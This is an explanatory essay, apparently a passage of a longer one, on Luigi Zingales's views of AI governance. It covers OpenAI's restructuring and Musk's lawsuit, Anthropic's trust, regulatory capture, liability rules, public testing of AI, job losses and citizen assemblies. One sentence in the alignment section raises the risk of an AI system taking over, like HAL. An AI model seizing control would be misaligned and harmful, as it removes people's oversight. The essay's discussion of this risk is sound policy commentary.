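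Zingales asked readers to imagine that Musk had given a charity a $50 million building for the free education of orphans, and the charity had then opened an expensive private nursery in it. Nobody would dispute that Musk had been wronged. The case against OpenAI looked less clear only because its promises were vaguer. Its founding document committed it to share its technology openly "when applicable", a phrase hard to enforce in court.

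Zingales gave two reasons why this mattered beyond OpenAI. Donors will give less if they cannot trust a charity to use their money as promised. And if OpenAI's conduct went unpunished, other founders could fund the first stage of a commercial start-up with tax-deductible donations.

The point about trust is the better of the two. Donors to OpenAI got no shares, so an investor who wanted a return would have little reason to fund a company this way. The scheme would mainly benefit founders and employees, whose early research donors had paid for. The orphanage comparison also assumes what Musk had to prove. OpenAI said it was still pursuing the same mission and needed commercial money to do so, a claim the nursery's owners could not make.

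Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, disagreed with Zingales in a ProMarket article. He argued that the law leaves it to directors with no financial interest to decide how a charity should pursue its mission. If Musk had wanted OpenAI to keep its technology open, Leff wrote, he should have insisted on a clear restriction in its founding documents. Leff thought the board's power to dismiss Altman over Microsoft's objections showed that the structure was legally sound, though he acknowledged that the rapid reversal of the dismissal raised doubts about how well it worked.

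Zingales did not think a different legal form would have kept OpenAI to its social purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside profit. But Zingales wrote that the form "enables but does not constrain" directors. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest, so a shareholder has almost no chance of forcing a profit-minded board to pursue the social aim. A PBC works while a founder with social values remains, as at the clothing company Patagonia, but may stop working when the founder leaves or changes their mind.

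### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and that the nonprofit would give up control in return for a minority stake. It argued that advanced AI needed far more capital than donors could supply. ProMarket reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut a $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

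Two months later a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Zingales pointed out on the podcast that the bid set a minimum for the nonprofit's value. A charity that gives up its assets must receive a fair price, and OpenAI's directors could hardly claim that a fair price was less than Musk's group had just offered. Whatever Musk's motives, Zingales said, he had made the conversion much more expensive for Altman.

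In April 2025 Zingales and McLean discussed the plan with Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the transcript, which Chicago Booth Review published as *Profit or Purpose?*, Zingales asked why new investors needed the nonprofit to give up control when they could already earn 100 times their money. The only reason he could think of was that the nonprofit's control would cost investors money only when the most profitable course was bad for humanity, which was when the public needed that control. A more innocent possibility is that investors feared the board's mistakes as much as its principles after watching it dismiss a successful chief executive without warning.

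McLean defended OpenAI more than Zingales did, arguing that other companies were building the same technology and that if OpenAI fell behind, it would lose its influence over how anyone used it. Hart and Zingales had discussed this problem in 2017. If a company gives up a harmful technology and a dirtier competitor takes its customers, the total harm may rise. They asked whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and left the question open. On the podcast, Zingales was stricter, saying that the nonprofit's directors had a duty to the mission and should not care about the money.

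He also asked Chan Loui what would happen to directors who broke that duty. She said an attorney general could remove them and perhaps impose penalties, but that they probably had insurance. "So, basically nothing," he replied. He concluded that charters, lawsuits, attorneys general and legal duties "all crumble in front of billions of dollars". He wanted the attorneys general to replace the board and make its members pay the legal costs themselves. But he suspected that OpenAI was courting California's elected attorney general with promises of charitable work in the state. The same month he signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the nonprofit's purpose.

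They had more effect than Zingales expected. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. According to ProMarket, Altman said SoftBank remained committed to its full investment. OpenAI could evidently raise the money without removing the nonprofit's control, as Zingales had suggested.

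OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. An agreement with California's attorney general confirmed that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

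The Foundation's 26 per cent stake is worth more than Musk's bid if OpenAI is worth more than about $375 billion. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in April 2025, but by the 2026 trial Musk's side put its value at $800 billion, which would make the stake worth $208 billion. On that figure, the charity did better than the floor set by Musk's bid, and it kept the control he had offered to buy. There is no evidence that his bid was the reason. Zingales had also proposed a more demanding test, that the charity should receive all the value OpenAI had already created and part of any later gain. The stake falls far short of that, but his test did not account for the investors' prior claims on the profits.

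The Foundation may also have less control in practice than on paper, because many of its directors sit on the business's board too. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board.

### The Musk verdict

Musk's case reached a jury in 2026, although Zingales had written that only an attorney general could bring such a claim. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust and a reversal of OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

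On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that they thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year limit. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Molo told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal and stressed that the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

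The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes Zingales's claim that OpenAI abandoned its purpose. But it reveals a difficulty that he did not consider in his article. A company drifts from its purpose gradually, so a donor who waits until the change is beyond doubt may miss the time limit for suing.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic tried to solve the problem before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. According to Fortune's report on the October filing, each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares and can do so without losing those votes.

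This should stop the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales described, because a bidder cannot win a vote without the founders. In their model, people who hold votes but few shares also have less to gain from a harmful policy. But public shareholders are powerless whether they want a safer company or a more profitable one, so the arrangement protects the founders' idea of the mission, not shareholder welfare. It is also open to Zingales's 2024 objection to PBCs, that everything depends on the founders keeping their values.

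The trust is meant to reduce that dependence, but it is not clear who would discipline the trustees. The Harvard Law Review chapter notes that Anthropic's lawyers named the company and its larger long-term stockholders as the parties who can sue them. Shareholders might well sue trustees who damaged the business, but they would be unlikely to sue them for permitting something unsafe and profitable.

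Investors may take the mission seriously. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some of them to pay less for its shares, which would make sense only if they expected it to cost them profit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct and is more sceptical, concluding that such structures cannot withstand financial pressure and that the prospect of selling shares to the public makes the pressure worse.

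Anthropic's structure also does little about superstakeholders. Its engineers can leave for a competitor as easily as OpenAI's could, and the company relies on Google and Amazon for money. The trust's authority over the most important decisions is uncertain too. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

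## How should AI be regulated if the companies can influence the regulator?

By 2025 Zingales had little faith left in company charters or principled boards. The remaining option is government regulation, but his own theory predicts that large companies will try to influence any agency that oversees them. He had already faced this problem in 2019, when he helped design a regulator for Google and Facebook.

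### The Digital Authority

Zingales chaired the committee behind that design. Its more than 30 members, mostly academics and policymakers, spent over a year studying how platforms affect markets, personal data, the news and politics, according to the Stigler Center's *Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms* (2019).

The committee saw network effects as one of the platforms' main protections and wanted to weaken them by requiring interoperability, as the United States once did with telephone companies. On data, it warned about default settings that people accept without understanding them, and about "dark patterns", screen designs that confuse or manipulate users. It wanted to support serious journalism with public money, distributed through vouchers, and to have platforms disclose their dealings with politicians and their funding of academics. According to ProMarket, the report called so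 much economic, media and political power in the same hands "incredibly dangerous for our democracies". The committee also proposed that the boards of monopolies should owe a legal duty to society, a kind of duty that OpenAI's board showed was hard to carry out four years later.

Its main proposal was a Digital Authority to oversee every aspect of the platforms. The agency would collect data on digital transactions, write rules letting users move their data between services, promote open technical standards, and review mergers alongside the Justice Department.

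The report's policy brief acknowledged that companies might capture the Digital Authority and turn it into a barrier to entry. To reduce the risk, it suggested putting the authority inside the FTC, at least at first, because the FTC oversees many industries and had a fairly good record of resisting capture. It also recommended that the authority be very open about its work.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC who had moved to the Charles Koch Institute, objected in the Washington Post that companies capture single-industry agencies more easily than general ones, and that an agency that writes rules is a more attractive target than one that enforces laws. Scott Morton and Zingales replied that capture was a real problem, but one that every government agency faces. They suggested rotating staff between the FTC's divisions and tightening the limits on officials who leave for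 industry. Chilson (2020), in *Thank you, Stigler Center, for the Compliment. Now Here’s Why You’re Wrong*, answered that the idea of using the FTC appeared in one paragraph of the policy brief and nowhere in the 313 pages supporting it, which repeatedly called for a separate regulator. President Trump's economic advisers also rejected the Digital Authority in February 2020.

Chilson was right that the report had treated capture as an afterthought, though both sides ended up favouring the FTC. That was an odd choice for Zingales, who two years earlier had presented the FTC's decision to drop its case against Google as a possible example of corporate influence.

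Senator Michael Bennet took up the idea of a separate agency in 2022 with a bill to create a Federal Digital Platform Commission that could fine companies up to 15 per cent of their global revenue. RealClearPolicy's *Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be Big Mistake* (2022) objected that the commission could regulate almost everything a platform did and would hold back innovation. Congress did not pass the bill.

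### Who should pay when AI causes harm?

In the Chicago Booth Review transcript from February 2025, Zingales gives AI regulation three aims: to settle who is liable for harm, to manage how fast people lose their jobs, and to achieve alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He does not revive the Digital Authority.

Zingales adopted a proposal on liability that Mullainathan had made in the 2023 interview. The law would hold the user of an algorithm responsible for the result instead of regulating the algorithm itself. If a hospital's medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, the patient could sue the hospital, just as if a nurse had given the advice.

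This rule suits a market that newcomers can enter easily. An American regulator may have no power over a company in China that publishes a free model, but an American court has jurisdiction over a hospital in Chicago that uses that model.

The rule also makes users take into account the harm they cause. Suppose that replacing a driver with software would save a haulage company $60,000 a year but cause $90,000 a year of extra accident damage. A company that has to pay for the damage will keep the driver, but one with an exemption will switch, and society will lose $30,000 a year. If the software were safer than the driver, liability would give the company another reason to switch. Zingales suspected that self-driving vehicles might already be safer than most drivers, but thought haulage companies would still hesitate because they understand the risks of drivers and not those of software. So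 liability can also delay a good technology, at least until insurers have enough data to price the risk.

A bigger weakness is that the user may be the wrong party to hold responsible. A hospital cannot inspect the inside of a model, while the developer can fix a fault for every hospital at once. Economists usually want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The hospital could demand a contract that makes the developer pay for such faults, but a developer with enough market power can refuse. Zingales did not raise this, which is surprising given his work on market power.

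Much also depends on who counts as the user. Mullainathan meant the organisation whose name is on the advice. That would be OpenAI when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash, but it would be the clinic when a clinic puts its own name on a service that runs on OpenAI's model.

Mullainathan would allow some safe harbours, which are legal exemptions for those who meet stated conditions. He would grant one for software that reads X-rays for people who otherwise have no access to a doctor, while checking whether it did more harm than good. Zingales was warier, and said that the safe harbour Congress gave internet companies in 1996 was "still haunting us".

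He meant Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects a website from liability for what its users post. The 2019 committee had described this protection as a major subsidy to platforms, and wanted them to lose it if they arranged content mainly to sell more advertising. In an October 2025 episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, *What Everyone’s Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, Zingales said that a company should be liable when its algorithm promotes some posts over others, because that is a form of editing. He had thought this would take a new law. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had argued in a book that courts could already read Section 230 this way, but he would not discuss it on the podcast because he was an expert witness in a case against social-media companies.

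The Medici vicious circle may explain why such exemptions last. An exemption helps an industry grow until it can afford to defend the exemption. But removing an exemption can also protect large companies, because Facebook can pay for lawyers and moderators that a new forum with two employees can't afford. Full liability for AI might similarly favour a large hospital chain over a small clinic.

### Crash tests for AI

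A patient who sues the hospital still has to prove that the software was at fault. Zingales worried that only the technology's owners understand it well enough to tell whether it was, so a court would have to trust them. He therefore wanted public agencies to test AI systems and publish the results.

Zingales's model was the car crash test, which he credited partly to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. An independent agency, rather than the manufacturer, crashes the car and publishes the results, which have sometimes shown that a bigger car is no safer. Buyers can use the results to compare cars, and injured drivers can use them as evidence in court.

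McLean doubted that this would work for AI. A car has one main use, while AI has so many that the government might need "10,000 different bureaus". There would be nobody to sue for some harms, for example if AI helped a foreign government infiltrate the United States or wiped out a town's jobs. Even if the tests were good, each side's lawyers would fight over them until the cases overwhelmed the courts.

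Zingales answered that if Facebook's use of AI let a foreign government interfere, the victims could sue Facebook. Many of the 10,000 bureaus already exist. Agencies approve medical devices and check the safety of cars and other products, and they need people who can test the software inside. When McLean pointed out that Elon Musk was then gutting federal agencies, Zingales said this was exactly the problem and that Musk wanted AI to develop "without any consequences", which is a guess about Musk's motive. Zingales conceded that his system would not prevent job losses, though it might slow them a little. He did not answer McLean's point about the courts.

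His reply about existing agencies is persuasive for X-ray software, which has a defined job and known correct answers, but weaker for a general chatbot. Narayanan explained on Capitalisn't that the easier an ability is to measure, the less it tends to resemble real professional work. A machine can mark a bar exam cheaply, but practising law is different from answering exam questions. Paying experts to judge realistic work costs thousands of times more, he said, and a public tester would have to pay again whenever a company changed its model.

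The plan answers only part of Chilson's old objection. It relies on courts that apply the law after harm has occurred, which fits his preference for enforcing laws over writing new rules. But he wanted one enforcer for the whole economy, and an agency that tests only cars or only medical devices is the kind he thought companies capture most easily. Zingales did not tell McLean how he would keep companies from influencing the people who test their products.

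### Jobs and the Luddites

Zingales expects AI to benefit society in the long run, as the Industrial Revolution did, but he notes that English weavers in 1810 had little reason to welcome that revolution. Some of them, the Luddites, smashed the machines that threatened their work, and the government used force against them. Zingales says the use of force brought mechanisation forward by a few years, and asks whether that was worth the deaths. He thinks France handled the change better and did not fall far behind. He concludes that slowing AI down, without blocking it, "would not be such a terrible thing".

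The history is more complicated than this. Britain did make machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and hanged 17 men at York the following January, some of them for murder or robbery. But the French army also fought silk weavers in Lyon in the 1830s, and hundreds of people died, though that dispute was about pay rather than machines.

His case for delay also depends on how fast AI improves. In February 2025 he repeated a description of its progress as a "double exponential", which might run 2, 4, 16, 256, where an ordinary exponential runs 2, 4, 8, 16. GPT-5 then improved on GPT-4 less than people expected, and by October he thought language models might be reaching diminishing returns, though progress in 2026 did not support this.

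Narayanan had helped to change Zingales's mind. Narayanan argues that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did, partly because rules and professional habits slow it down. For example, most of the American doctors who use AI use it for tasks such as typing up dictated notes, since regulators must approve medical devices and patients can sue. Zingales thought there was "some wishful thinking" in this. He said that parts of Silicon Valley wanted to abolish these restraints, and that some people there imagined a small state where medical devices didn't need approval and doctors weren't liable. Narayanan replied that they were not close to succeeding, and that if they did, it would be a failure of democracy more than a problem with AI. Zingales finds the two hard to separate, because he expects the companies that gain from AI to push to remove whatever slows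 it.

He also feared that the job losses would come during an economic crisis. He thought AI was in a stock-market bubble, and that when it burst, companies might use the crisis to reorganise around AI. He said American industry did this with mass production in the 1930s, when productivity rose quickly while many people were out of work.

Zingales has said little about how to delay the change or who should compensate the losers. One of his guests, the economic historian Joel Mokyr, also thinks AI is probably in a bubble but wants to move faster because an ageing population and a warming climate are urgent problems, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI* (2026).

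### Alignment, and who should decide

Zingales has no plan for alignment. He called the risk of an AI system taking over, like the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "pretty serious", and admitted he was "a little bit at a loss" about what to do.

McLean asked how a government could define safety when specialists disagree about it. Zingales answered that specialists are a biased group even before anyone pays them. He argued that people rarely spend years mastering a field in order to stop it, so those who become AI experts tend to be optimists. He compared a government trying to oversee AI to the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, who had only a limited understanding of the bomb his scientists were building.

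This argument is clever, but its prediction is wrong. People who choose to study AI probably believe it will be powerful, but many also think it will be dangerous. By September 2026 the heads of AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophe.

His argument about money and data is stronger. In October 2025 he pointed out that private companies hold most of the valuable data and can shape what gets published by choosing which academics see it. Narayanan said people assume that every computer science professor has ties to large technology companies or a start-up on the side. He wanted at least some experts to take no money from the industry. A testing agency would need to hire such experts, and there are few of them.

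Another way to avoid relying on experts is to ask the public. In the 2023 interview Zingales raised the idea of citizen assemblies, which the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore supports. A randomly chosen group of people studies a question, discusses it and reaches a decision. Such a group would be hard for companies to capture in the usual way, because its members have no campaigns to fund and soon return to their ordinary jobs.

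Mullainathan loved the idea. He had been arguing that people hold different values, so even a company director appointed to represent "the public interest" would have to choose among several versions of it, and that acting only where everyone agrees would achieve too little. He suggested letting different companies reflect different opinions, or having groups of citizens vote on particular design choices. He thought electricity or water companies might be a good place to experiment first. Neither he nor Zingales said who would brief the citizens, and if specialists did, the bias Zingales complained of would return.

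### Did the industry seek a safe harbour?

In February 2025 Zingales predicted that technology billionaires, whom he called "broligarchs", would push for a safe harbour for AI. He reasoned that customers facing full liability, such as the haulage companies in his example, would be slow to adopt AI, so its sellers would try to have the liability removed.

Proposals for safe harbours followed. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect a developer from civil suits over errors when a professional such as a doctor used its product, if the developer had published certain information about the model. An early version of a California bill that year offered developers a defence against injury claims if a private body had certified their models. This would have reversed the purpose of Zingales's crash test, since passing would have protected the company against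 victims' claims. In 2026 OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for some very large disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

These bills partly confirm the forecast, but they protect the companies that develop AI, while Zingales's reasoning was about the companies that use it. The Lummis bill would leave the doctor responsible, which is close to the rule Zingales endorsed. His own proposal would move liability from developers to users, which would give developers much of what they might otherwise have to lobby for.

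Other lawmakers went in the opposite direction. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed letting people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other defective products. Since January 2026 a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself, which is roughly Mullainathan's principle.

There was also a campaign for pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Pre-emption is not quite the same as a safe harbour. The House's ban targeted laws that single out AI, so it might not have protected a hospital from an ordinary negligence suit.

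Zingales did not foresee that some technology investors would support liability. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) describes an interview in which the investor Joe Lonsdale said that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, and used this as an argument against regulating them. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, agrees about liability but thinks it is pointless without suitable regulation. Zingales's case for testing agencies rests on a similar idea, that a right to sue is of little use to someone who cannot prove what went wrong.

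The companies have also asked for other exemptions. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout says their demands include immunity from the laws against collusion, pre-emption of state laws, and a regulator that deals only with AI. Such a regulator looks rather like the stand-alone agency that most of the 2019 report called for. Stigler would have expected the industry to ask for such an agency, even though Zingales's committee wanted it to restrain the industry.
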